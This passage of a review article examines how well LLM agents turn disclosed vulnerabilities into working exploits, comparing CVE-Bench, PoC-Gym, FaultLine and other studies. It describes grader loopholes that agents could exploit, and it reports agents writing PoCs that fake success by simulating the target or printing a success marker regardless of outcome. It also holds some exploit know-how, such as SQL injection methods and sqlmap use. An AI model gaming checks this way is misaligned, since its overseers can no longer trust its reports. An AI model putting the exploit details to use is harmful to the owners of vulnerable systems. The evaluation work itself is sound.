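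In the one-day condition, but not the zero-day condition, the agent also receives the flaw's description from the National Vulnerability Database. The paper prints an example of each condition, so readers can see exactly what the agent received, which the April study left unclear. Some descriptions reveal a lot about how to exploit the flaw. The one for D-Tale, a Python package for viewing data, states that a secret key is written into the program's configuration and that an attacker can use it to forge a login. It also includes the address to use to get past a further restriction.

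The name "zero-day" has the same problem here as in the June study, because the CVE entries date from May and June 2024. Any attack that achieves a goal also counts as a success, even if it doesn't use the listed flaw. On a payroll system, the general-purpose agent AutoGPT logged in as the administrator through an SQL injection in the login form, although the listed flaw was an injection on another page. The easier flaw would be just as useful to an attacker, but counting it means that a success rate on CVE-Bench is the share of applications an agent can attack, which may be higher than the share of listed flaws it can exploit.

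### The first results

The group tested three agents using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with five attempts per task and at most 30 steps per attempt. The agents were AutoGPT; Cy-Agent, which was built for capture-the-flag problems; and T-Agent, which is the team of agents from the June study with sqlmap added. According to the results section, the best agents solved 13% of the tasks without a description of the vulnerability and 25% with one.

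The paper's figures are inconsistent. In the introduction, T-Agent scores 13% *with* a description and Cy-Agent 2.5%. According to the results section, AutoGPT did better without descriptions than with them, so it must have scored below 13% with them, which leaves no agent that could have scored 25%. The conclusion and the caption of the results chart both repeat the 25%, so the mistake is probably in the introduction, but the figure remains somewhat uncertain.

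If the 25% is right, it is the fair comparison with the 87% from April 2024, because both agents had descriptions of the vulnerabilities. The gap is then about 62 percentage points, which is still very large but smaller than the 74 points between the 87% and the abstract's 13%.

T-Agent's successes also bear on Rohlf's argument about existing tools. When it had no description of the vulnerability, 68% of its successful attacks read the database, which the paper attributes to sqlmap. In one attack on a billing system, sqlmap found the injection point. The supervising agents then told the SQL team to write its own attack without the tool, and 12 attempts failed. When the team went back to sqlmap, the tool extracted the whole database. The model still had to choose the tool, find the secret table in the output and have another agent upload it, but sqlmap found and exploited the vulnerability.

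### Errors in the grading

Four months after CVE-Bench came out, members of the group and researchers from several other institutions published a checklist for benchmarks of this kind, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes two ways a score can mislead. A task may be possible to complete without the ability it should test, or the grader may accept an attempt that did not complete the task. The researchers assessed ten popular benchmarks and found each kind of problem in seven. In the airline part of one benchmark for customer-service agents, a program that did nothing scored 38% and beat an agent running on GPT-4o.

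They also found two errors in CVE-Bench. The first concerned time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data by making the database pause if a guess is right. For example, an attacker could inject a command into the town library's database that means "wait five seconds if the first letter of the librarian's password is A". If the page loads slowly, the guess was correct. The grader checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log. An agent could therefore pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never carried out the command. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points, the equivalent of 13 of the 40 tasks.

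The second error was in the test of whether an agent could make the web server contact a forbidden address. The agent was on the same network as the forbidden server, so it could contact that server directly without attacking the application. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing this part of the test in trial runs. After they blocked direct requests, success rates fell by 10%, presumably also percentage points, which would be four tasks.

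It is unclear how much these errors affected the published results. The 32.5-point overestimate can't be in them, because the top score was only 25%. Zhu and colleagues say the checklist improved the benchmark "during development", so they probably fixed the first error before the March tests. The March paper also describes a stricter check on database access, which requires the agent to upload the contents of the secret table. But for the forbidden server, it mentions only a check that a request arrived. If agents could still use the shortcut in March, even the 13% and 25% figures may be too high.

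The errors show that an automatic grader is not necessarily more accurate than a person reading logs. But it is easier to correct, because the researchers could change the program and grade the agents again once they had found the errors.

The checklist also supports several criticisms of the April 2024 study. Its items for developers include releasing data and evaluation code, reporting statistical significance, including suitable baselines, and avoiding dependence on outside websites that change.

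### Newer scores

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, report the newest detailed results in *CyberEvolver*, which tested four models on version 2.1 of CVE-Bench. Their agent studies the log of each failed attempt, rewrites its own instructions and tools, and tries again, up to 16 times per target. Its highest scores were with Kimi-K2.5, solving 37.5% of the tasks when given no descriptions and 45% when given them.

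The agent achieved most of that without the rewriting. An unchanged version, also with 16 attempts and Kimi-K2.5, solved 20% of tasks without descriptions and 37.5% with them. The rewriting therefore added seven tasks without descriptions and three with them. In a single attempt, the unchanged agent solved 18.3% without descriptions and 26.1% with them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, reportedly scored higher than these models, reaching 90% on version 1.0 of the benchmark. Fan and colleagues used a different version and tested none of OpenAI's models, so the 45% doesn't show what the strongest models can do.

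The table below shows the newer scores alongside the group's 2024 figures. The June study's figures come from the first version of the paper, and those for the single agent are calculated from the ratios reported there.

| Test | Model and agent | Attempts per task | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 study | GPT-4, single agent | 5 | 7% | 87% |
| June 2024 study | GPT-4, single agent | 5 | about 20% | about 74% |
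| June 2024 study | GPT-4, team | 5 | 53% (later 42%) | – |
| CVE-Bench, March 2025 | GPT-4o, best agent | 5 | 13% | 25% |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, 2026 | Kimi-K2.5, T-Agent | 4 | 35% | 37.5% |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, 2026 | Kimi-K2.5, CyberEvolver | up to 16 | 37.5% | 45% |

The results don't show that agents got worse between 2024 and 2025, because the flaws, the model, the agent, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two sets of tests. It isn't even clear whether some of these changes raised or lowered the scores. For example, all the flaws in CVE-Bench are rated critical, which could mean they are harder or easier to exploit, since the rating partly reflects ease of exploitation. The group could have separated these causes by running its April agent, with the original prompt, on CVE-Bench, but the paper reports no such run. A score near 87% would have suggested that the agent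 was unusually good, and one near 25% that the April flaws were unusually easy or the grading too generous.

The rows for T-Agent are more informative because Fan and colleagues ran it with several models on the same tasks. When given descriptions, it solved 37.5% of the tasks with Kimi-K2.5 but only 20% with DeepSeek-V3.1, so an agent's score depends heavily on the model.

How much a description of the vulnerability helps also varies. In the April 2024 experiment, it raised the number of solved tasks from one to 13 out of 15. For CyberEvolver with Kimi-K2.5 on CVE-Bench, it raised the number only from 15 to 18 out of 40. One reason may be that CVE-Bench accepts any successful attack, so an agent without a description can look for an easier flaw. The agent may also learn what to try from the list of eight goals. The large effect in April 2024 does not seem to hold for hacking agents in general.

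### How far the benchmark answers the critics

CVE-Bench is the group's strongest answer to the complaint about secrecy. The group published the code and environments, printed its changes to the agents' prompts, and named the exact model snapshot. One pass through the tasks costs less than $100. Fan and colleagues ran their own agents on it, which is good evidence that the release is usable. A 2026 audit of exploit artifacts also tried one of the benchmark's solutions. The April result still can't be checked, because its agent, prompt and logs remain private.

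The group has also addressed the complaint that outsiders could not tell what counted as a success. The goals and the grader, including its mistakes, are public. But the paper doesn't mention testing the attacks on patched versions. That would have shown which attacks used the listed flaws and which used another flaw, as AutoGPT did on the payroll system, or a loophole in the grading.

The sample size is only modestly better. With ten successes in 40 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 14% to 40%, which is still too wide to distinguish between most agents. The paper again doesn't report how many candidate flaws the researchers dropped because they couldn't reproduce them.

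No one has yet made the comparison with ordinary tools that Rohlf demanded, and it matters more now that the team includes sqlmap. The reference exploits for nine of the 40 tasks read data from a database, the kind of attack that sqlmap automates. Anyone can now try a simple sqlmap script on those tasks, which was impossible with the February 2024 websites.

His most important objection, that the agent may look up the answers, also remains. The printed instructions don't forbid agents from searching for published exploits, and the paper doesn't report how often any did. The group itself used published proofs of concept, where they existed, to write its reference exploits. Newer models may also have memorised the answers, because the CVE entries have been public since mid-2024 and the benchmark's code since 2025. A score of 90% from a model released in 2026 could reflect hacking skill, memory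 of these particular flaws, or both.

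## Independent tests on other disclosed vulnerabilities

In 2025, three teams outside the Illinois group published tests of whether language models can turn a known flaw into a working attack. They chose their own flaws, models and rules for success rather than rerunning the April 2024 experiment, so their scores, from 0% to 72%, neither confirm nor refute its 87%. Two of the teams tested the same flaws repeatedly while changing what they told the models, which helps explain what such a score depends on.

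### Eighty web flaws, stage by stage

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested three agents on 80 flaws in web software. They had started with 20 agents, tried most of them on only three CVEs, and rated them on 16 features, such as error handling and ease of installation. They kept two programming agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and one hacking agent, CAI. They ran each with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all newer than the GPT-4 used in the April study.

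The researchers searched a public database for seven types of flaw and found 744 candidates. They dropped those in projects larger than 30 megabytes, which left 224. Of these, they kept the 80 that affected web applications and whose vulnerable code they could retrieve. The size limit probably made the set easier than web software in general.

In the full task, the agent received the source code and the CVE description. It had to build a running copy of the software, find the flaw, write a proof of concept and show that it worked. The researchers also tested each stage separately, giving the agent the correct results of the earlier stages. They limited each run to 60 minutes, and the agent worked from the command line without a browser. People checked the results by hand.

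| Stage | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | Range across all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a running copy of the software | 29% | 20–39% |
| Names the vulnerable line in its top three guesses | 24% | 18–35% |
| Writes a proof of concept that runs without errors | 70% | 25–70% |
| Triggers the flaw with it | 21% | 9–21% |
| Completes the full task in one attempt | 10% | 4–14% |
| Completes the full task in at least one of three attempts | 22.5% | 10–22.5% |

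OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that ran for 56 of the 80 flaws but triggered only 17 of them. (A breakdown by type of flaw implies 14, not 17.) Counting every program that ran as a success would have given a success rate of 70%. Liu and colleagues describe this gap as common to all the agents, but its size varies widely. CAI with GPT-4.1 wrote only 20 programs that ran, and 16 of those triggered the flaw.

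*ExploitBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in harder software when it tested models on disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Publicly available models reached the patched code on nearly every flaw but usually stalled well before taking control of the program. An unreleased preview model could run code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. Where agents get stuck therefore depends on the model, and the 2025 results don't show where newer models would fail.

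### Libraries and services

In Liu and colleagues' test, the agents did best on prototype pollution, a flaw in JavaScript libraries that lets an attacker change properties shared by many objects in a program. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 completed the full task for five of the eight prototype pollution flaws and 13 of the 72 flaws in web services.

| Type of flaw | Software built | Full task completed within three attempts |
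|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution (libraries) | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder) | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Server-side request forgery | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Remote code execution | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| SQL injection | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

An agent can usually install a library with one command, but a web service may need a database, a front end, a back end and user accounts working together. The two columns are close in every row, which suggests that much of the difference between types comes from installing the software rather than attacking it. However, the agent did almost as well on request forgery as on the libraries, although request forgery is also a flaw in services. In the April study, the researchers had installed the software themselves.

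Even with models of that period, a system could exceed 22.5% on the full task. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work among several agents and has others criticise the results. It rebuilt the software and produced a working exploit for 428 of 841 CVEs (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. But it also read the patches and advisories, including any proof of concept in them, while Liu and colleagues deliberately kept specific proofs of concept out of their prompts. The two systems were also tested on different vulnerabilities, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra information and how much from the division of labour.

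Liu and colleagues put the cost of a successful run with OpenHands at $2.19. They seem to have priced every token at the higher output rate, although most of an agent's tokens are input, so the run probably cost less. But the figure leaves out failed runs. At a 10% success rate, if failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost about $22.

### Removing the login details

The zero for SQL injection is surprising, because it is one of the best-known attacks on websites and the Illinois group's February 2024 agent had managed the simplest form every time. Liu and colleagues suspected that the agents were failing to log in. They ran all nine combinations on 12 SQL injection flaws under three conditions, which makes 108 cases per condition. The effects of a missing login show up clearly in the counts that their percentages imply:

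| Help with logging in | Flaws triggered, all combinations | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply a login token | 54 of 108 | 8 of 12 |
| Agent must log in by itself | 30 of 108 | 6 of 12 |
| No login information | 3 of 108 | 1 of 12 |

A login token is a string that proves to the server that a user has already logged in. When given one, the best combination triggered two-thirds of the flaws, so its failure in the main test is weak evidence about its knowledge of SQL injection. The abstract understates the loss from incomplete login information as "over 33.3%". The total fell by 44% when the agents had to log in by themselves and by 94% when they had no information.

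A browser might have helped, since many login pages are awkward to use from the command line. In a separate test on ten flaws, letting the model reason for longer helped some agents set up the software and find the vulnerable file, but none of them triggered more flaws.

### One hundred flaws with increasing context

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote proofs of concept from prompts, and the researchers ran them against the vulnerable software. They spent over 121 person-hours checking more than 2,900 proofs of concept by hand.

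The 100 flaws were all in web applications written in PHP. In each round, the researchers drew one flaw at random from each of five types and kept each one if the software was open source and they could reproduce the flaw. They needed 35 rounds, which implies about 175 draws, so they discarded roughly 43% of the flaws they drew. They kept 31 cross-site scripting flaws but only 12 file-upload flaws, so the set contains more of the types that are easy to reproduce.

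| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the full files that the patch changes | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch, all relevant functions and the address to start from | 38% | 54% |
| The same, with guided steps, worked examples and feedback | 68% | 72% |

Even the 8% overstates how well the models could work out an attack from a description. In three of the eight successes, the description included explicit exploit details. The CVE text for the program Demokratian, for example, contains the exact input for the SQL injection, so the model only had to put it in a web address. In the other five, the description clearly identified the cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter.

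With only the public information, the models often lacked what they needed to reach the flaw. Suppose a library website's results page loads only for readers who come through the search form. A model given only the code of the results page can write a correct attack that the site still rejects. This kind of information was missing in 81% of GPT-4o's failures and 86% of DeepSeek-R1's, even when the models had the patch and the changed files. Zhao and colleagues extracted it from the source code by hand for the fourth condition.

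The description-only condition resembles the test that Rohlf proposed, and the 8% score fits his suspicion that the April agent relied on published exploits. But Zhao and colleagues' models could neither search the web nor explore the target. An agent with a browser could have found the library's search form, so the low score may be due to the lack of a browser as much as the lack of a published exploit.

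The scores of 68% and 72% required a lot of human help. The researchers extracted the relevant functions, judged whether each attack input had worked in a small test program, and ran failed attempts on the real application to find which files those attempts had not reached. They passed this feedback to the model, which could revise its answer up to three times for each of the two checks. GPT-4o gained 30 percentage points from the guided prompts and feedback, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 18. These gains make it more plausible that the Illinois group's withheld prompt had a large effect, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the feedback.

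Other studies also find that information matters, though its effect varies. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models six levels of context on 68 CVEs. Scores rose substantially when data from the National Vulnerability Database was added to the description and identifier, then levelled off. However, the researchers had GPT-5.2 grade the exploits against known ones and did not run them, so a high score doesn't mean that an exploit works. People need the extra information too. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), researchers reproduced 27 CVEs after filling in missing details from other public reports.

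Zhao and colleagues rightly criticise the April study for its small sample and undisclosed prompts. They also complain that it doesn't state the types of flaw, although it lists all 15, and that it used only text as input, although its agent had a browser and a terminal. They promise to release the data from their own study once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

### The identifier-only test for memorised answers

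Many of the flaws in these tests were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have remembered the exploits. To check this, Zhao and colleagues gave the models only a CVE identifier and asked for a proof of concept. The models got the software, the type of flaw and the method of attack wrong. The researchers concluded that memory had a negligible influence on their results, but they don't report how many identifiers they tried.

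This test would catch a model that had memorised exploits by CVE number, but a model may need a different cue. Suppose a blog post described the attack on the library website and named the software and the loans page but not the CVE, perhaps because the CVE didn't exist yet. A model trained on that post would fail the identifier-only test. It might still recall the attack when a description mentioned the loans page, and Zhao and colleagues supplied descriptions in every condition of their main experiment.

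Code could be an even stronger cue. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025), which proposes a replication study on software repair, suggests that telling a model exactly where a flaw is may help it recall a fix from its training data. If the same is true of exploits, adding the vulnerable functions to the prompt could have improved both the models' reasoning and their recall. The identifier-only test can't separate the two effects.

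Other teams have used different checks for memorization, each with its own limitation. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge if a flaw is exploitable, had models continue the text of public code changes and found no near-exact copies in 38 attempts. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorization, but a model could remember how an attack works without remembering the wording. *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect flaws, compares the dates of the test cases with the models' training cutoffs. It flags up to 59% of the cases as possibly included in recent models' training data, yet the four strongest models scored better on the unflagged cases, perhaps because the flagged ones were harder. Possible exposure to an answer therefore doesn't show that a model's score is inflated.

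The best evidence against copying in Zhao and colleagues' study is that the National Vulnerability Database accepted 14 of the generated proofs of concept and Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploits, accepted nine. Those databases presumably had no equivalent already. But an exploit might have been available elsewhere, and the 23 acceptances don't show whether the other successes were copied.

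### Teaching exercises with the names removed

In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) tried to prevent recall by changing the code in five exercises from SEED Labs, a widely available set of security lessons. The exercises cover a race condition, attacks on a program's memory, and Dirty COW, a well-known flaw in the Linux kernel. The researchers kept the vulnerabilities the same but removed the explanatory comments, then made a second version in which they replaced the names of variables and functions with labels such as "var1" and "function1".

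They tested five models, including GPT-4o, and had another copy of GPT-4o coach each one for up to 15 rounds. They counted the errors in the final code by comparing it with their own solutions. Some models appear to have solved the original format-string and race-condition exercises, but none solved any of the renamed ones. GPT-4o typically made only one or two errors per attempt.

Jin and colleagues give two possible explanations. The models may have remembered the SEED solutions and failed to recognise the renamed programs, or they may rely on meaningful variable names, such as "buffer" rather than "var1", to understand code. One model, Dolphin-Mistral, did best on the originals and much worse on the renamed versions, which the researchers take as a sign that it had trained on the exercises. But reliance on meaningful names could produce the same pattern. A third version with new but meaningful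 names would help to separate the explanations. If the models succeeded on it, the loss of meaning would be the more likely cause of the failures.

The drop is also small in absolute terms. The researchers describe ten attempts at each exercise, apparently one per model and version, and nine of the ten attempts at the format string exercise failed. So at most one model solved the original version, and chance could easily explain why none solved the renamed one.

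The models could not run anything, which probably made the exercises harder for them than for an agent. Every attempt at one of the memory attacks used the wrong amount of padding, which depends on the distance between two memory addresses. The researchers suspect that poor arithmetic caused the error. An agent with a terminal could have measured the distance with a debugger, or tried different values until one worked.

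### Why the scores differ from 87%

The table compares the three studies with the April 2024 experiment.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Information and tools | Success rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, April 2024 | GPT-4 agent | 15 disclosed flaws | Description, running target, browser, terminal, web search | At least one of five attempts works | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three agents, three models each | 80 web flaws, including set-up | Description, source code, command line, no browser | At least one of three attempts works | 10–22.5% |
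| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | 100 PHP flaws | From description only to full context with feedback; no tools | All three attempts work | 8–72% |
| Jin and colleagues | Five models | Five teaching exercises, original and renamed | Source code and coaching; no tools | No errors that would stop the exploit | None of the renamed exercises solved |

The rule for counting successes can by itself change an agent's score greatly. The April agent succeeded in about 30 of 75 attempts, with the successes spread over 13 flaws. Zhao and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited only if all three attempts succeeded. If Fang and colleagues had applied that rule to three randomly chosen attempts out of the five at each flaw, their agent's expected score would have been between 3% and 27%, depending on how the successes were distributed among the flaws. The rule probably lowered the scores of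 Zhao and colleagues' models less, because their tests used a setting that makes a model's answers much the same each time.

Liu and colleagues' full task was harder than the April one because the agents had to install the software. A fairer comparison uses the stage at which the agents were told where the flaw was and only had to exploit it. At that stage, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered an average of 21% of the flaws per run, compared with the April agent's 40% success rate per attempt. This reduces the gap from about 64 percentage points to 19.

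Missing login details may explain about half of what remains. The agent triggered none of the 12 SQL injection flaws in the main test, but it triggered eight of them when it had a login token. Adding those eight would raise its score from 21% to about 31%. A token might also have helped with other types of flaw, but the researchers didn't test this.

The rest of the gap could have several causes. The April agent had a browser and could search for published exploits, the flaws it was tested on may have been easier, and its success criteria may have been looser. Claude Sonnet 4 is also newer than GPT-4 and would be expected to do better under equal conditions, so these other factors may matter more than the remaining gap suggests. Liu and colleagues have published their materials, so other researchers could rerun the exploitation stage with a browser but no web search, and then with both, to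 measure how much each contributes on these 80 flaws.

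## Exploits that report success without reaching the flaw

Only a manual check showed that many of the proofs of concept (PoCs) in Liu and colleagues' test ran without errors but did not trigger the flaw. A PoC can also print a message that the attack worked when it didn't. In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (February 2026), Gezgin, Das and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used PoC-Gym, their system in which AI agents write PoCs for known flaws in Java software. In 338 runs the agents produced 116 apparent successes, but 51 of these (44%) never executed the vulnerable code.

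### Two checks on each PoC

The 20 flaws come from CWE-Bench-Java, a public collection of 120 vulnerabilities in Java projects. Gezgin and colleagues tested three combinations of agent and model: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Codex with either GPT-5 or gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

In each run, the agent received the vulnerable source code, the CVE description and a language model's suggestion for how to prove that the attack had worked. The agent then had to write a single Java program that attacked the software and printed a success marker if the attack worked. The first check was whether this program exited normally and printed the marker. If the program failed this check, the agent saw what had gone wrong and tried again, apparently up to ten times.

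In most runs, the agent also received a trace, a list of the lines of code that an attacker's input might pass through before reaching a dangerous operation. An analysis tool produced candidate traces, and a language model chose up to five per flaw, each for a separate run. In these runs, the first check also required the program to reach the last line of the trace.

The researchers ran the second check afterwards, and the agent never saw its result. They logged which parts of the software each PoC executed and compared the log with the location of the real flaw, which the curators of CWE-Bench-Java had identified from the patch. In the example of the town library's website, a program that only prints "I have read a stranger's loans" passes the first check, but to pass the second it must make the server run the faulty code that looks up loans.

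The table shows how many of the 20 flaws each combination appeared to exploit and how many of those PoCs reached the real flaw. With traces, one successful run per flaw was enough.

| Agent and model | No trace: first check | No trace: second check | With traces: first check | With traces: second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
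| Codex, gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total (of 60) | 52 | 22 | 31 | 21 |

Without traces, gpt-oss-20b had the highest score on the first check and the lowest on the second, so a benchmark that relied on the success marker would have ranked it first.

The total of 116 apparent successes counts runs, not flaws. The 60 runs without traces produced 52 of them, so the runs with traces must have produced the other 64, of which 43 reached the flaw. The share of false successes was therefore 58% without traces and 33% with them. But the traces did not lead the agents to reach more flaws. The agents reached 21 flaws with traces and 22 without, although they had up to five runs per flaw with traces and only one without.

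### How a PoC comes to report a false success

Gezgin and colleagues also read the PoCs and found several recurring mistakes. In some PoCs, the agent had hard-coded the outcome. One PoC targeted a flaw that could let an attacker run code on a server that uses Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting Java services. The PoC contained its own imitation of a script engine, the component that runs such code, so the attack took place entirely inside the PoC and did not involve Dubbo's own scripting code.

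Other PoCs simulated the vulnerable software. The library plexus-archiver unpacks archives, and a crafted file name inside an archive could make it write a file outside the intended folder. One agent wrote its own unpacking method with the same mistake and attacked that method instead of the library. A comment in the code reads "simulates the vulnerable extraction logic in plexus-archiver". This PoC would print the same message if the library had been patched.

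A third group of exploits printed the success marker regardless of the result. Another PoC for Dubbo checked for a file that a real attack would have created. If the file was missing, the program still printed the marker, because the agent had treated reaching that point as sufficient proof.

The last kind presents the normal use of a function as an attack. The library plexus-utils can run system commands, and its flaw was in how it handled quotation marks in them. One PoC used the library to run a harmless command that creates an empty file, then treated the file as evidence of an exploit. The function is meant to run commands, so the file did not show that the PoC had exploited the flaw.

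Some errors began before the agent wrote any code. According to Gezgin and colleagues, a quarter of the model-written descriptions were unrelated to the actual CVE, and 60% of the traces were invalid. For Hutool, a collection of Java tools with a flaw in how it unpacks archives, one trace led through code for listing the files in a Java package. The agent followed it and wrote a program that requested a file whose path contained the word "malicious". The program would print the success marker if that word appeared in an error message, so an ordinary "file not found" message that repeated the path would have triggered it.

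The agents had instructions to check for a visible effect before printing the marker, but this evidently wasn't enough, since they wrote the checks themselves. They also had to avoid networking, put everything in one file and write small stand-ins for missing components. These rules make it hard to attack software that needs a web server or a database, and may have encouraged imitations. Without traces, all six apparent successes on SQL injection flaws were false. The 44% is therefore partly a result of PoC-Gym's rules, and agents working on a complete running system might produce fewer false successes.

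### PoCs that reach the flaw without exploiting it

A PoC that never runs the vulnerable code can't have exploited the flaw, as long as CWE-Bench-Java records the right location. But a PoC can run that code without exploiting anything. The PoC that used plexus-utils normally may be an example, because all three combinations passed the second check on that library, with and without traces.

An even clearer case involves a SQL injection flaw in JeecgBoot, a platform for building web applications. In the paper's example of a successful run, the last line of the trace writes "SQL Injection!" to JeecgBoot's log. That line belongs to a filter that looks for injected commands, so the filter seems to have caught the attack. The PoC then assembled a database query in its own code, printed what the query "would be", and reported success because the query contained the malicious text. With traces, all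 three combinations passed the second check on JeecgBoot. If their other PoCs resembled this one, the second check accepted attacks that had failed.

*FaultLine* (Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gives a rough idea of how common this is. It tested an agent of the same name on 100 known flaws in Java, C and C++ projects. The agent's PoCs executed a function that the patch had changed in 31 projects, but only 16 of those PoCs passed a manual inspection. So almost half of the PoCs that reached the vulnerable code were not valid exploits, although executing a patched function is a looser standard than PoC-Gym's second check.

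PoC-Gym's sample is also small. The 116 apparent successes come from tests on only 20 flaws, and they are far from independent. In 12 of the projects, at least one combination reached the flaw. In seven others the agents produced only false successes, and in one they never passed the first check. A different set of 20 Java projects could easily give a figure well above or below 44%, and the results are weak evidence of the rate in other programming languages.

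### The rerun of FaultLine

Gezgin and colleagues used FaultLine as the baseline for PoC-Gym. FaultLine has a model trace the path from an attacker's input to the vulnerable operation, list the conditions the input must meet on that path, and then write the PoC. For example, cron-utils, a library that reads schedules, rejects any schedule with the wrong number of parts before it reaches the vulnerable line. FaultLine identified this condition, but a general-purpose agent running on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, missed it.

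Gezgin and colleagues reran FaultLine's published PoCs for the 14 software flaws that both studies cover and found five valid. Of the other nine, four failed to build, four ran without reaching the flaw, and one behaved as if the software were not vulnerable. Gezgin and colleagues had not heard back from FaultLine's developers when they wrote their paper.

These results don't show a failed replication. Nitin and colleagues claimed success on 15 of 70 Java flaws, or 21%. At that rate, about three of the 14 PoCs would be valid, and the rerun found five. Their paper doesn't list which 15 projects succeeded, so they may have already counted all nine failures as failures. Cron-utils, the one project whose PoC the paper describes in detail, also succeeded in the rerun. The replication would have failed only if some of the 15 claimed successes had turned out to be invalid, and nobody can tell from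 the two papers whether any did.

Gezgin and colleagues also write that approaches such as FaultLine rely on print statements or output-based checks. This fairly describes the check that FaultLine's agent had to pass while it was working, which required only that the project build and that the test exit with an error. An unrelated crash could also cause such an error. For their published score, however, Nitin and colleagues also logged which functions each PoC executed and then inspected the remaining candidates by hand. They had already noticed agents that simulated the vulnerable code or only searched the source for a suspicious line, and their prompt forbade both.

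PoC-Gym may not be better than FaultLine. Its best score with Claude Sonnet 4 was 8 of the 14 flaws tested on both systems, against FaultLine's 5. This is a difference of 21 percentage points, described in the abstract as a 21% higher success rate. PoC-Gym succeeded on four flaws that FaultLine missed, and FaultLine on one that PoC-Gym missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 38% of the time. PoC-Gym also had a newer model and up to five runs per flaw. GPT-5 also scored 8 of 14 with a single run per flaw and no traces, so the traces may not explain the improvement.

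### Where the figure of 71.5% comes from

The abstract of the February version of the PoC-Gym paper states that 71.5% of the PoCs were invalid, a figure that has circulated on security sites. The current version gives 44%. The February version contained both figures, so the lower one doesn't mean that the researchers later found fewer bad PoCs. The 44% is the share of apparent successes that failed the automatic second check. The 71.5% is the share that people judged invalid when they read the PoCs. It should be higher, because a reader can also reject a PoC that reaches the flaw without exploiting it.

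The February version is inconsistent about what the 71.5% refers to. According to the abstract, it came from inspecting both successful and failed PoCs, but in the discussion section it is a share of the successful ones. The second reading fits the numbers better and would mean that about 83 of the 116 apparent successes were invalid and 33 were real. If all 33 were among the 65 that reached the flaw, only about half of those 65 were real exploits, close to FaultLine's 16 out of 31.

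The lower figure, 44%, is easier to defend because it comes from comparing logs with a recorded location, while the February paper describes its manual inspection only briefly. But it is best read as a minimum for the false successes in this experiment, and the manual figure may well be closer to the truth.

An undated post on sechub.in, *Hacking using AI-written exploits*, attributes the 71.5% figure to the wrong system. It credits Nitin and colleagues with a 36% success rate, then says researchers tested "the same approach" in 2026 and found 71.5% of the successful PoCs invalid. Nitin and colleagues, who developed FaultLine, reported success rates of 16% overall and 21% for Java. The 36% matches the 5 out of 14 in the rerun, and the 71.5% describes the output of PoC-Gym's own agents, which ran on different models. The post also presents manual validation as new in the 2026 study, although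 Nitin and colleagues had inspected their PoCs by hand. Its title describes the PoCs as "almost all fake", which overstates even the 71.5% figure.

Neither percentage can be used to correct the Illinois group's results. PoC-Gym's agents wrote the program used to determine whether they had succeeded, whereas in the April 2024 study people judged attacks on running software. Those people may have misjudged some attacks, but PoC-Gym does not estimate how often.

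### A faulty checker in another system

Researchers who write their own checkers can make mistakes too, as the CVE-Bench team did. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mistake in PoCGen, a 2025 system that writes exploits for JavaScript packages. PoCGen's checker for command injection, an attack that makes a program run the attacker's system commands, accepted exploits that did not work. Tran and colleagues corrected the checker and applied it to both PoCGen and their own system, PoCEvolve, which builds on PoCGen.

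When the systems received only the patch and the surrounding code, PoCGen running on GPT-4o-mini exploited none of the 28 command injection flaws, while PoCEvolve exploited nearly half. With a newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus, PoCGen exploited about 11% and PoCEvolve about 75%. Tran and colleagues present PoCEvolve as an improvement on PoCGen, so they have an interest in PoCGen doing badly. But they held both systems to the same standard, and a stricter checker could have lowered PoCEvolve's score as well.

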